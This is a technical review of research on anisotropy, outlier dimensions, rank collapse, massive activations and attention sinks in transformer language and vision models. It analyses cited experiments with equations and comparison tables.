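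*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows that dominant directions still matter after the last layers have erased the sink vector. Xu took the final hidden state of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models at the 128th token of 1,024 web documents, and replaced its component in the weakest 5% of directions with the average over other documents. Xu then compared the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

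The changes in the weakest directions moved the logits only 0.09 to 0.29 times as far as the random changes did, measured by squared distance. But on average they altered the predicted distribution and raised the loss several times as much. They changed the most probable token in 25–48% of documents, compared with 10–29% for the random changes.

The explanation is that distance counts every token equally, while the prediction depends on a few plausible ones. If $\delta_t$ is the change in token $t$'s logit and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, the squared distance (ignoring any shift shared by all tokens) is

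$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'} (\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2.$$

For small changes, the KL divergence between the old prediction and the new one is approximately

$$F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'} p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2.$$

Suppose two tokens each have probability 1/2, and a change raises one logit by $\epsilon$ and lowers the other by $\epsilon$. Then $D = 2\epsilon^2$ and $F = \epsilon^2/2$. If the two tokens each have probability one in a million, the same change gives the same $D$, but $F$ is about $10^{-6}\epsilon^2$.

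A direction can have a small singular value because most of the vocabulary hardly differs along it, yet still separate the most probable next tokens. Xu found that the weakest directions account for a much larger share of the difference between the two most probable tokens than between two random tokens. Most of this effect is typical of common tokens in general. For pairs drawn according to their average probability, the share was 7 to 11 times that of random pairs. For the two most probable tokens, it was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the probability-drawn pairs.

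Xu's method replaced the component with an average, which keeps any constant part, so the damage must come from losing information about the particular context. In another test, he replaced each document's weak component with that of a second document whose top prediction was the first document's second-ranked prediction. In nine of the ten models, this moved the odds between the two predictions toward the second document's top prediction more than random replacements did.

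Xu's result is consistent with Cancedda's account of the attention sink, which concerns earlier layers. For the last layers, Cancedda also found that removing the dark directions does more damage than removing random ones. Xu's result is consistent with the account of entropy neurons too, because Xu held the normalisation's scale fixed and so measured a different route from the one those neurons use. Xu's bottom 5% band is also much wider than GPT-2 small's dozen near-empty directions, and its average squared singular value is still 31–41% of the average over all directions.

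In a typical document, replacing the weak directions raised the loss no more than replacing random ones, and the most affected tenth of documents accounted for most of the extra loss. In nine of the ten models, replacing the strongest 5% of directions raised the total loss at least as much. Still, a direction's size in the unembedding is a poor guide to its meaning, because the strongest direction largely follows word frequency and some of the weakest help choose between words that fit the context.

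### Why BERT seems to behave the other way round

Outlier dimensions first attracted attention in models that fill in masked words, where the effect on common tokens looks reversed. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) defined outliers by a model's weights instead of its activations. For most of the BERT models in the paper, a coordinate counted as an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its weight and bias in the layer's final LayerNorm were both at least three standard deviations from the mean.

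BERT base has two such coordinates. Zeroing their LayerNorm weights and biases throughout the network changed only 48 parameters out of 110 million, but raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Zeroing two random coordinates made almost no difference in either model.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that removing BERT's outlier dimensions made it predict common tokens more often and rare ones less often on 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. Removing outliers had the opposite effect in most of the next-token predictors that Macocco and colleagues tested.

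The training objective probably doesn't explain this difference. Masked words have the same frequency distribution as other words, so the derivation of the baseline applies to BERT too. Kobayashi and colleagues deleted the final LayerNorm bias in BERT and GPT-2, and the predictions of both models moved away from the corpus frequencies. StableLM-2-12B, a next-token predictor, also responds to the removal of its outliers the way BERT does.

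Macocco and colleagues mostly measured something different from Puccetti and colleagues. They zeroed coordinates in the last layer, just before the unembedding, where a constant value directly affects the logits. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed coordinates in all twelve layers, which damages the computation that leads up to the prediction. In one example they examined, this largely removed the attention BERT normally concentrates on separators and punctuation. Kovaleva and colleagues had found that zeroing the outliers in BERT's last layer alone did little harm, and that the harm grew as they included earlier layers.

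BERT's architecture explains why such damage would favour common words. BERT has an extra fully connected layer and LayerNorm between its last layer and its output embeddings, and the bias of that LayerNorm holds much of the frequency baseline. Zeroing the outliers in the twelve layers removes information about the context but leaves this bias unchanged, so the model should fall back on common words. Pythia-12B's last-layer outliers are part of the baseline, so removing them has the opposite effect. The results differ mainly because the two groups defined outliers differently and removed them in different places, and BERT's extra LayerNorm determined what was left. A direct test would be to zero Pythia's outliers in every layer, or to apply the last-layer criterion to the input of BERT's output embeddings.

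BERT's outliers are still related to frequency, but to the frequency of the token the model is reading. Puccetti and colleagues found that the sizes of two outlier coordinates correlate with that frequency, one most strongly in the middle layers and the other in the first layers.

To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, they trained a smaller BERT three times from the same starting weights and measured accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the most damaging outlier lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9% in a run with a separator token after every sentence, from 79.2% to 47.4% in a run with about a tenth as many separators, and only from 76.8% to 74.4% in a run that replaced many common tokens with random rare ones.

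The last run suggests that unequal frequencies contribute to the outliers. But it also scrambled the text and produced a worse model, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that removing outliers may have hurt this model less because its performance was already lower. The run with fewer separators does not fit well with the idea that very frequent separators cause the outliers, since removing its outlier did more damage. Puccetti and colleagues also found outliers in a vision transformer, which reads image patches and has no word frequencies to learn. Removing two coordinates lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

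## Does anisotropy appear under other objectives, or before any training?

Word frequencies can't explain outlier dimensions in a vision transformer, and anisotropy in general can be tested the same way. If predicting words of unequal frequency makes hidden states point in similar directions, the effect should be weaker in models with other objectives and nearly absent in untrained models. Godey and colleagues ran the broadest version of this test. Their measurements are more convincing than their conclusion that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention.

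### Characters, sound and images

Godey and colleagues began with language models that read characters or bytes. CharacterBERT builds each word's vector from its characters but still predicts whole words. CANINE reads characters and has two versions, one trained to predict word pieces and the other to predict characters. MANTa-LM and ByT5 read and write bytes. For each layer, they averaged the cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states from a Wikipedia corpus.

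Every model had a high average cosine in at least one layer. The models that predict only characters or bytes tended to have higher averages than the others, and ByT5's decoder, the half that writes the output, had extremely high ones. The rare-token account predicts the reverse, because these models have few rare entries to push away. (They do have some, since 13 of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding.)

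The result is weaker evidence against the idea that hidden states store a frequency baseline. In English text, a space is roughly 300 times as common as a "z", so their log frequencies differ by about 5.7. That is close to the gap of 6.2 between "the" and "Monday" in the earlier example, so a byte model needs a baseline with nearly as wide a range.

In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Two of these models also learn from uneven targets. Whisper predicts the word pieces of a transcript, and HuBERT predicts which cluster of sounds a masked stretch of audio belongs to, with some sounds much more common than others. Wav2vec 2.0 is a better test of whether uneven targets cause anisotropy. It learns to pick the right sound unit from a set of candidates, and its loss includes a term that encourages equal use of the units, yet it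 is anisotropic too.

Among vision transformers, MiT was nearly isotropic and ViT had low average cosines in every layer, while BEiT and DeiT had clearly positive averages in some layers. DeiT is the most informative because it is trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. Storing a default distribution would barely reduce its loss, so skewed frequencies in the training targets can't be the only cause of anisotropy.

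The convolutional image networks in the comparison were isotropic, except for ResNet-50, which became more isotropic with depth. This doesn't establish that self-attention is responsible for anisotropy, because some of these networks use batch normalisation, which removes a shared mean by subtracting each coordinate's average over a batch of images. Godey and colleagues point out that ConvNeXt is isotropic without batch normalisation. However, their convolutional group also includes CvT, a vision transformer with convolutions added. CvT and MiT both use self-attention and are close to isotropic, so self-attention doesn't guarantee anisotropy. It isn't necessary either, since the recurrent network ELMo has high average cosines without it.

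Godey and colleagues tested whether average cosines rise with the length of the mean in all these models. The test does not account for the spread, and it also has little statistical power. A 12-layer model gives about a dozen data points, so a rank correlation must reach roughly 0.6 to be significant. GPT-2's result depended on which correlation they used. For images, the 2024 paper reports that anisotropy follows the mean in transformers but generally not in convolutional networks. An earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), describes the opposite pattern, so this comparison is weak evidence.

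### What a shared offset does to attention

Godey and colleagues next tested one transformer block with BERT's random starting weights. They fed it sequences of 512 random embeddings, added the same vector $b$ to all of them, and varied the length of $b$. The block's outputs always had a slightly higher average cosine than its inputs. As $b$ grew longer, attention became sharper, meaning that each position put more of its weight on a few tokens, but this effect was small when $b$ was short.

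Some algebra shows what kind of sharpness this is. Let $W$ be the product of the query and key weights. Leaving out scaling and bias terms, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$(x_i+b)^\top W (x_j+b) = x_i^\top W x_j + x_i^\top W b + b^\top W x_j + b^\top W b.$$

The softmax compares the scores of different $j$ for the same $i$, so the second and fourth terms cancel because they don't depend on $j$. The offset therefore acts only through $b^\top W x_j$, which is the same for every $i$. A long offset makes all positions attend to the same few tokens. Attention sinks have that pattern, but a head that links each pronoun to its noun has to attend to a different token from each position.

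The researchers added the offset $b$ by hand, so the experiment shows that an offset can sharpen attention but can't show that a need for sharp attention creates one.

They also found a length of $b$ at which the block's outputs are as long as its inputs. This length is similar to that of hidden states in the trained BERT, which suggested to them that representations stabilise there. A simpler explanation is that every BERT block ends in LayerNorm, which at initialisation gives each output a length of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. The inputs must therefore match the outputs at some length of $b$. The trained model's hidden states have also passed through LayerNorm.

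To study training, Godey and colleagues used MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with different random starts and saved checkpoints. They averaged the queries and the keys in each attention head over 128 text samples. During training, the two averages in almost every head came to point in nearly the same direction or in opposite directions. They mostly pointed the same way in the first layers and opposite ways in the last layers. This is unlikely to be chance, because two random directions in a head's 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.125. Attention also became sharper in every layer. The main analysis follows one random start, but the others behaved similarly.

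They infer that the aligned averages produce large dot products, which make sharp attention easier. But most of that effect cancels too. Write each query as $\bar q + \delta_i$ and each key as $\bar k + \epsilon_j$. The score is then

$$\bar q\cdot\bar k + \delta_i\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\epsilon_j + \delta_i\cdot\epsilon_j.$$

The first term, the product that Godey and colleagues tracked, is the same for every key, so it doesn't change the softmax output. Alignment could still matter if the keys differ from one another mainly along $\bar k$, because $\bar q\cdot\epsilon_j$ would then be large for some of them. Godey and colleagues didn't test this.

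The MultiBERT results are also confounded, because all the models have the same architecture and learn to fill in masked words. A frequency baseline and sharper attention would both develop during such training, so either could accompany the drift without causing it. Training the same architecture on text with equal token frequencies would help to separate their effects.

### Why attention makes vectors more alike

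The small rise in cosine similarity across the untrained block fits the theory of rank collapse. An attention head's output at each position is a weighted average of token vectors, multiplied by a matrix. These averages resemble one another more than the token vectors do, so repeated averaging should make the vectors at all positions alike.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved this for networks with only attention layers. Let $r$ measure how far the vectors in a text are from being identical. Two positions get different outputs only if their attention weights differ. The relevant differences in attention weights are proportional to $r^2$, and they act on vectors that differ by about $r$. One layer therefore turns $r$ into at most about $c\,r^3$, where $c$ depends on the size of the network's weight matrices. If $c = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, then $r$ is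 at most about $10^{-3}$ after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry the original vectors past the attention layers. Dong and colleagues removed these connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and the vectors quickly became nearly identical, both before and after training. With the connections in place, the models avoided this collapse. Their proof about residual connections shows only that some weights avoid collapse, such as weights that make every attention layer output zero. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites later work on conditions under which residual connections alone don't prevent collapse.

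Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, derive how fast the average cosine grows in an untrained transformer. When the starting query and key weights are small, attention is almost uniform, so in a long text it returns the average of all the tokens. The deviations cancel in that average and only the mean $m$ survives. Suppose the attention weights multiply squared lengths by $\sigma^2$, and the residual connection multiplies the old vector by $\alpha$. After adding the two, their equations give

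$$|m|^2 \to (\sigma^2+\alpha^2)\,|m|^2, \qquad s^2 \to \alpha^2 s^2.$$

Each attention layer therefore multiplies $|m|^2/s^2$ by $1+\sigma^2/\alpha^2$. Without a residual connection, $\alpha$ is zero, and a single layer removes all the variation. With $\sigma = \alpha = 1$, each layer doubles the ratio.

The ratio's growth also depends on where the model normalises. BERT normalises the sum after each block, so the ratio grows by the same factor each time. GPT-2 and Llama normalise only the input to each block, so the vectors in the residual stream get longer and later layers change their direction less. If these vectors start with length 1 and $\alpha = 1$, each attention layer adds $\sigma^2$ times the current average cosine to $|m|^2$ and leaves $s^2$ unchanged.

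The table applies these rules to attention layers alone, starting from an average cosine of 0.05. The last column uses BERT's initial weights, which have a standard deviation of 0.02. With 768 coordinates, the value and output matrices each multiply squared lengths by about 0.31, which gives $\sigma^2 \approx 0.094$.

| Attention layers | Normalise after each block, $\sigma^2=1$ | Normalise before each block, $\sigma^2=1$ | BERT's starting weights |
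|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.995 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 24 | above 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

Twelve layers of attention with BERT's actual starting weights raise the cosine similarity only to 0.13, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.51 in layer 11 of the trained model. Averaging by untrained attention therefore seems to account for little of BERT's anisotropy, though this calculation leaves out the feed-forward blocks.

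Those blocks are themselves a source of anisotropy. Giorlandino and Goldt give a formula for a feed-forward block with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two inputs are perpendicular and the block has no biases, its outputs have an expected cosine of $1/\pi \approx 0.32$. This is because ReLU leaves no negative coordinates, and vectors without negative coordinates can't point in opposite directions. (ResNet-50 also ends its blocks with ReLU, which may be why it was the exception among the convolutional networks.) An untrained transformer can therefore acquire a shared mean from its feed-forward blocks alone.

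Attention can amplify a mean shared by all texts only if something else has supplied one. Rank collapse makes the tokens of one text alike, whereas anisotropy is usually measured as an average over tokens from different texts. If the embeddings have no shared mean and two texts have no tokens in common, the averages of the two texts point in unrelated directions, so collapse would enlarge the context part of the hidden state rather than the shared mean. The feed-forward blocks can supply a shared mean, and so can the text itself, because unequal word frequencies give even random embeddings a slight one. If 1% of random token pairs are the same word, the average cosine is about 0.01 before any training.

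Training may also weaken the averaging. Giorlandino and Goldt show that when the query and key weights exceed a critical size, each position attends to only a few tokens and the outputs stay diverse. If training sharpens attention, as it did in MultiBERT, it should reduce averaging from its level at initialisation, unless all positions attend to the same token, as they do when a shared offset sharpens attention.

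Models that people use probably didn't start out collapsed. When Giorlandino and Goldt initialised a 60-layer BERT in the collapsed regime, it failed to train. In next-token predictors, the positions also can't all converge to one average, because each attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the first attends only to itself. Positions late in a long text may still converge.

Whether LayerNorm affects collapse is less settled. Dong and colleagues argued that it doesn't, but *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* cites a 2024 proof that LayerNorm can slow collapse when each position attends to only some of the others, though collapse continues for certain value matrices.

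### Transformers with nearly isotropic outputs

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer (2024) present counterexamples from the large Pythia models, whose embedding spaces are isotropic. They define isotropy as an even spread around the origin, so a large shared mean makes a space less isotropic. They also found that anisotropy did not develop during training as earlier theories had described. They attribute the large models' isotropy to the final LayerNorm, whose learned parameters come to favour it.

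If "inherent" means unavoidable, this result refutes Godey and colleagues, as do their own measurements of MiT and CvT. But if it means that most transformers are anisotropic in at least some layers, both papers can be right. The final LayerNorm can remove a dominant direction that exists everywhere below it. It removes PC1 this way in Pythia-160M, and PC1 also dominates the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B. That dominance reflects massive activations, not the shared mean, but it shows that representations can be evenly spread at the output without being evenly spread in the middle layers.

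Isotropic outputs are also a weak test of the self-attention account, because no attention layer takes them as input. If hidden states are anisotropic because this makes attention sharper, they need not stay anisotropic after the last attention layer.

The large Pythia models are harder to reconcile with the objective account, which concerns the output layer. They predict the next token on ordinary text, so they need a frequency baseline, but it can be a small part of the hidden state. If the output vectors vary strongly along the frequency direction, a short offset can produce the right logits. An offset one-third as long as the typical deviation gives an average cosine of $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. The objective can therefore require a constant component without determining how anisotropic the hidden states are.

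### Changing the architecture or the objective

Mamba, a state space model, can be used to test whether anisotropy appears without attention. It reads text in order, updating a running state, and learns by next-token prediction. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) treats rank collapse as a problem for state space models as well as transformers. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) took Mamba-130M's raw state at the end of each sentence and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between sentences. A shared mean about 100 times as long as the typical deviation from it would produce that value.

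The tiny deviations still carry information. A classifier that used only these states predicted the sentiment of film reviews with 79% accuracy. On a test of grammatical acceptability, though, it gave the same answer for all 1,043 sentences.

Wagh and Singh suspect that Mamba's weights push every update in a similar direction, but they didn't test this or measure an untrained copy. It is unclear how unusual Mamba is. They report an average of 0.45 for its mean-pooled outputs on ten unrelated sentences, but 0.997 on a benchmark of sentence pairs. Some of those pairs have similar meanings, which may explain part of the gap. RoBERTa, a transformer, scored 0.984 on the same benchmark with the same pooling. The safest conclusion is that a model can have an extremely dominant shared direction without self-attention. Mamba is trained on the same kind of objective as GPT-2, so the objective could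 be the cause, but so could Mamba's architecture.

In Llama models, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, compared versions with one-way and two-way attention. The base version of Sheared-Llama-1.3B lets each position see only earlier ones. Another version allows attention in both directions and had extra training in filling in masked tokens. They expected two-way attention to reduce anisotropy, because earlier work had found less of it in BERT than in GPT-2. Instead the average cosine between random words rose in every layer. (The paper's conclusion mentions increased isotropy, but its measurements show the reverse.)

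Rank collapse theory predicts a change in this direction, because every position averages the same tokens under uniform two-way attention, while each position averages a different set under one-way attention. However, the training task changed along with the attention, so we can't tell from this comparison which change was responsible.

Two further versions keep the two-way attention and add contrastive training, which brings matching sentences closer together and pushes others apart. The average cosine fell when the matching pairs were two noisy encodings of the same sentence, but rose to the highest level of any version when the pairs came from labelled data. Both versions have the same architecture, so the difference must come from the training task or its data. This is better evidence that the objective affects anisotropy than any comparison between unrelated models, although neither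 task involves predicting words by frequency.

Image models provide a similar comparison for position directions. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan et al., 2026) studies eight vision transformers. Six learned partly or wholly by predicting masked patches of an image. The other two were DINO, which learns to give different crops of an image similar representations, and DeiT3, which learns from class labels.

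They looked for principal components that respond the same way to photographs and synthetic noise. For each component and patch position, they recorded how often the coefficient was positive in each kind of image. They summarised the agreement in a score, which was highest when the component almost always had the same sign at a given position. All six masked models had at least two components with scores above 0.75, while DINO and DeiT3 had none. In the masked models, the two highest-scoring components mainly distinguished left from right and top from bottom.

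This is probably because predicting a missing patch requires information about where it belongs. With 256 patches in an image, position narrows the possible answers considerably. In most of the masked models, the scores rose again in the last layers, just before the prediction, which fits this explanation. The pattern also appeared in DINOv3, which encodes position inside the attention calculation instead of adding a position vector to the input.

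Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues conclude that the masked objective causes these directions. However, they didn't run a controlled experiment; they compared finished models that differ in size, data and other training details. The most closely matched models, DINO and iBOT, have the same architecture, but iBOT adds a masked objective, and only iBOT has the high-scoring components. A training objective can apparently create dominant non-semantic directions even when there are no word frequencies to learn, but these directions encode position and don't explain a mean shared by every patch.

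## Why does one direction take over the middle layers?

Unlike a direction that encodes position, which is obviously useful for filling in missing image patches, the direction that dominates the middle layers of most language models has no obvious use. It comes from massive activations, which barely differ from one text to the next. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the two largest in LLaMA2-7B over 100 texts. They averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of about 5.5% of those values, while the median magnitude in the same hidden state was about 0.2. These activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, hardly change until layer 30, and then fade.

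### A constant in the attention output

From layer 3 on, most of LLaMA2-7B's attention goes to the tokens that have massive activations. Attention scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative, while the scores for these tokens are slightly positive. Because the softmax is exponential, one token with a score of 1 gets about 80% of the attention even against 100 tokens with scores of −5.

Let $v_i$ be token $i$'s value vector, $p_{k,i}$ the attention it gets from position $k$, and $C$ the set of special tokens. A head's output at position $k$ then splits into two parts:

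$$\sum_{i \in C} p_{k,i}\,v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} p_{k,i}\,v_i.$$

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the first part was nearly the same at every position and very similar across texts. The attention block therefore adds roughly the same vector everywhere, as a bias term would.

If models form massive activations to obtain an attention bias, supplying that bias directly should make the activations unnecessary. A test of this compared three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with an extra learned token at the start of every text, and one with an extra learned key and value in every head that belonged to no token. All three performed equally well, but only the third had no massive activations.

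Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, narrowed down the cause in Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave a token more than 30% of its attention on average. In the standard model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. When they added a learned key with its value fixed at zero, 73% of heads had a sink on that key and none had one on the first token. The massive activations disappeared and the loss stayed the same. Adding a value without a key made almost no difference.

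The constant vector in the attention output is therefore optional. The key matters because it gives a head somewhere to put attention without adding much to the output. When Gu and colleagues set the extra value to a large vector instead of zero, the sinks moved back to the first token.

### How an early block creates the spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how these values arise and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write them into the residual stream. They persist because the amounts that later blocks add to the same coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel them by writing values of the same size with the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 first writes the values, and the feed-forward block of layer 31 cancels them.

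The feed-forward blocks in these models use a design called SwiGLU:

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big).$$

The block multiplies its input by two matrices and applies SiLU to one of the results. It then multiplies SiLU's output by the other result, coordinate by coordinate, and maps the products back to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

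In the blocks that start the spike, certain rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ point in nearly the same direction $s$. Both then measure how far the input extends along $s$, and their product is the square of that amount. For an affected coordinate $k$,

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a large constant and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$. The last step uses the fact that a normalised input has length $\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 coordinates, an input in a random direction has an average $\cos^2\theta$ of 1/4,096, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. An input exactly along $s$ gives 4,096 times as much, and even a cosine of 0.5 gives about 1,000 times as much.

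This formula explains the odd regularities of massive activations. Few coordinates spike because few have a large $\lambda_k$. Those that do share almost the same trigger direction $s$, so they spike together, in ratios that depend only on the constants $\lambda_k$.

Normalisation then gives the next block almost the same input from each affected token, whatever the token means. One hidden state of LLaMA2-7B contained massive values with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. These fit two tokens, each with two massive values in a ratio of about 1.7. RMSNorm rescales each token's vector to length 64, which turns both pairs into about 55 and 33. At the token with the larger pair, it shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to about 0.004.

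Each head computes its key for these tokens from this near-constant input, so the key is nearly constant too. A head has a sink if its queries lie closer to that key than to the others. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys in LLaMA3-8B are unusually short and that its high attention scores come from the small angle between those keys and the queries.

The late cancellation probably matters for predicting the second token from the first position. If the spike remained, the final normalisation would leave almost nothing else, and the prediction could hardly use the first token's identity.

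### Why almost any first token sets it off

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested seven models by placing each vocabulary item at the start of a text. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had stayed close to their initial values. Items that developed massive activations at the start rarely did so at later positions.

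The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1. Its attention output is then a fixed linear function of its normalised hidden state. At later positions, attention mixes in other tokens, so the output depends on the text. Training can therefore shape the linear function so that first tokens, and few others, point along the trigger direction. Full stops and line breaks can also point along it because several early heads at those positions attend mainly to the token itself.

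A fixed linear function is only part of the explanation. SiLU suppresses inputs that point away from $s$, so the inputs for nearly all tokens have to point toward it. The token embeddings could share a component that attention turns toward $s$, or an earlier feed-forward block could add a shared component. The exceptions fit the first possibility, because embeddings near their random starting values would lack a component learned in training. If that is correct, a shared mean in the embedding table helps create massive activations, and anisotropy would have a small causal role here.

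Repeating a single token throughout a text tests the explanation. In models that encode position only inside the attention scores, as Llama models do, attention at every position then averages identical vectors, so its output is the same as at the first position. Gu and colleagues proved that all the hidden states in these models are then identical. Every position has massive activations, and attention spreads across all positions. In two Llama models and Mistral-7B, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 92–99% on ordinary text to zero on repeated tokens. GPT-2 XL adds a position vector to each embedding, so the first copy still differs from the rest, and 62% of its heads still had a sink there.

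*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, after the first attention layer, a linear boundary separates first tokens from later ones. A small set of neurons then gives both first tokens and repeated tokens long vectors.

### One layer or several?

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, argue that massive activations always start in one layer. They found it between layers 2 and 7 in ten models. In Qwen3-4B it was layer 7 for every kind of input they tried, with lengths from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000.

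They also give the normalisation before the feed-forward block a larger role. Its learned weights enlarge the coordinates in which the first token already has large values. Removing this normalisation made the massive activation much smaller but did not eliminate it. The feed-forward block is the main amplifier but not the only source, since the first token still developed raised values in the middle layers without it, although they faded later.

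In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage, rather than at a single layer. The location is uncertain even in Llama models. Shi and colleagues put the spike at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented it in the closely related Llama 3 8B by intervening in the first layer. The first layer may set up a spike that becomes obvious only in later layers.

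Shi and colleagues also saw massive activations reappear in the last two layers but did not explain why. These activations may be the outputs of the blocks that cancel the spike, since those outputs are just as large.

### How one long vector dominates a layer

A spike at one token is enough to dominate the statistics of a whole text. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The squared components of all the hidden states along that direction then add up to $M + \alpha R$. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ belongs to the direction that makes this sum as large as possible, so

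$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use this result to show that the top direction's share of the total, $M + R$, is at least $(c+\alpha)/(c+1)$, where $c = M/R$. In a text of 1,000 tokens whose first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, $c$ is about 10, and the share is at least 91% even if all the other vectors are orthogonal to the first. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long, the share is at least 99.9%. This analysis doesn't subtract the mean, but the same arithmetic produces the extreme PC1 shares in middle layers.

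In six models, the entropy of the singular values tended to fall from layer to layer as the first token's vector grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.9. Low entropy means that a few directions account for nearly everything. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the theoretical bound on the entropy almost equalled the measured value.

They propose that language models work in three phases: early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it into a prediction. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states did best between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, which they attribute to compression. This inference is weak, because the theorem requires only one long vector and doesn't imply that the other tokens are compressed. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, those tokens have no comparably dominant direction of their own.

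Their intervention in Llama 3 8B is more informative. They deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and entropy stayed near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero, so the sinks in this trained model depend on the spike.

### Changing the architecture and keeping the objective

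Shi and colleagues go further and attribute sinks in general to massive activations rather than to the softmax. But in their own attention maps, Qwen3-4B already has a sink in the attention block of layer 7, which runs before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activation. They respond that the first token's direction is already fixed by then. If so, a sink requires a distinctive direction but not a massive activation.

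Training models from scratch gives a clearer answer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. They counted an attention head as having a sink if, on average, it put more than 30% of its attention on any one token in the first half of a 64-token text. The baseline model has 32 heads per layer, each with 128 dimensions.

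| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise each block's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalise inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a squashing function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| GeLU feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
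| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| 32 heads of 8 dimensions | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of 8 dimensions | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| Context-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Context-dependent gate on each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One context-dependent gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
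| Fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Every model in the table learned from the same text with the same next-token loss. Several predict as well as the baseline although their largest activations are 7 to 40 times smaller. Next-token prediction is therefore not sufficient to produce massive activations. (The optimiser also matters, since training the baseline without weight decay raised its largest activation to 12,275.)

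The normalisation changes work for different reasons. Normalising a block's output prevents any single block from adding an enormous value to the residual stream. DynamicTanh, the squashing function, acts on each coordinate separately, so a large value in one coordinate doesn't shrink the others, and a spike can no longer turn different tokens into the same vector.

The lowest value, 92, came from normalising inputs only for queries and keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret this as confirming that spikes exist mainly to influence queries and keys. Another explanation is that the value projections and feed-forward blocks now receive the raw hidden state. A spike of several thousand would dominate their input, so training would strongly discourage it.

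Sinks remained common in all three normalisation variants. With DynamicTanh they were more common than in the baseline, and the first token still served as the reference point. Massive activations are therefore only one way to make a sink. The dependence on massive activations that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B applies to a model that had already learned to use them.

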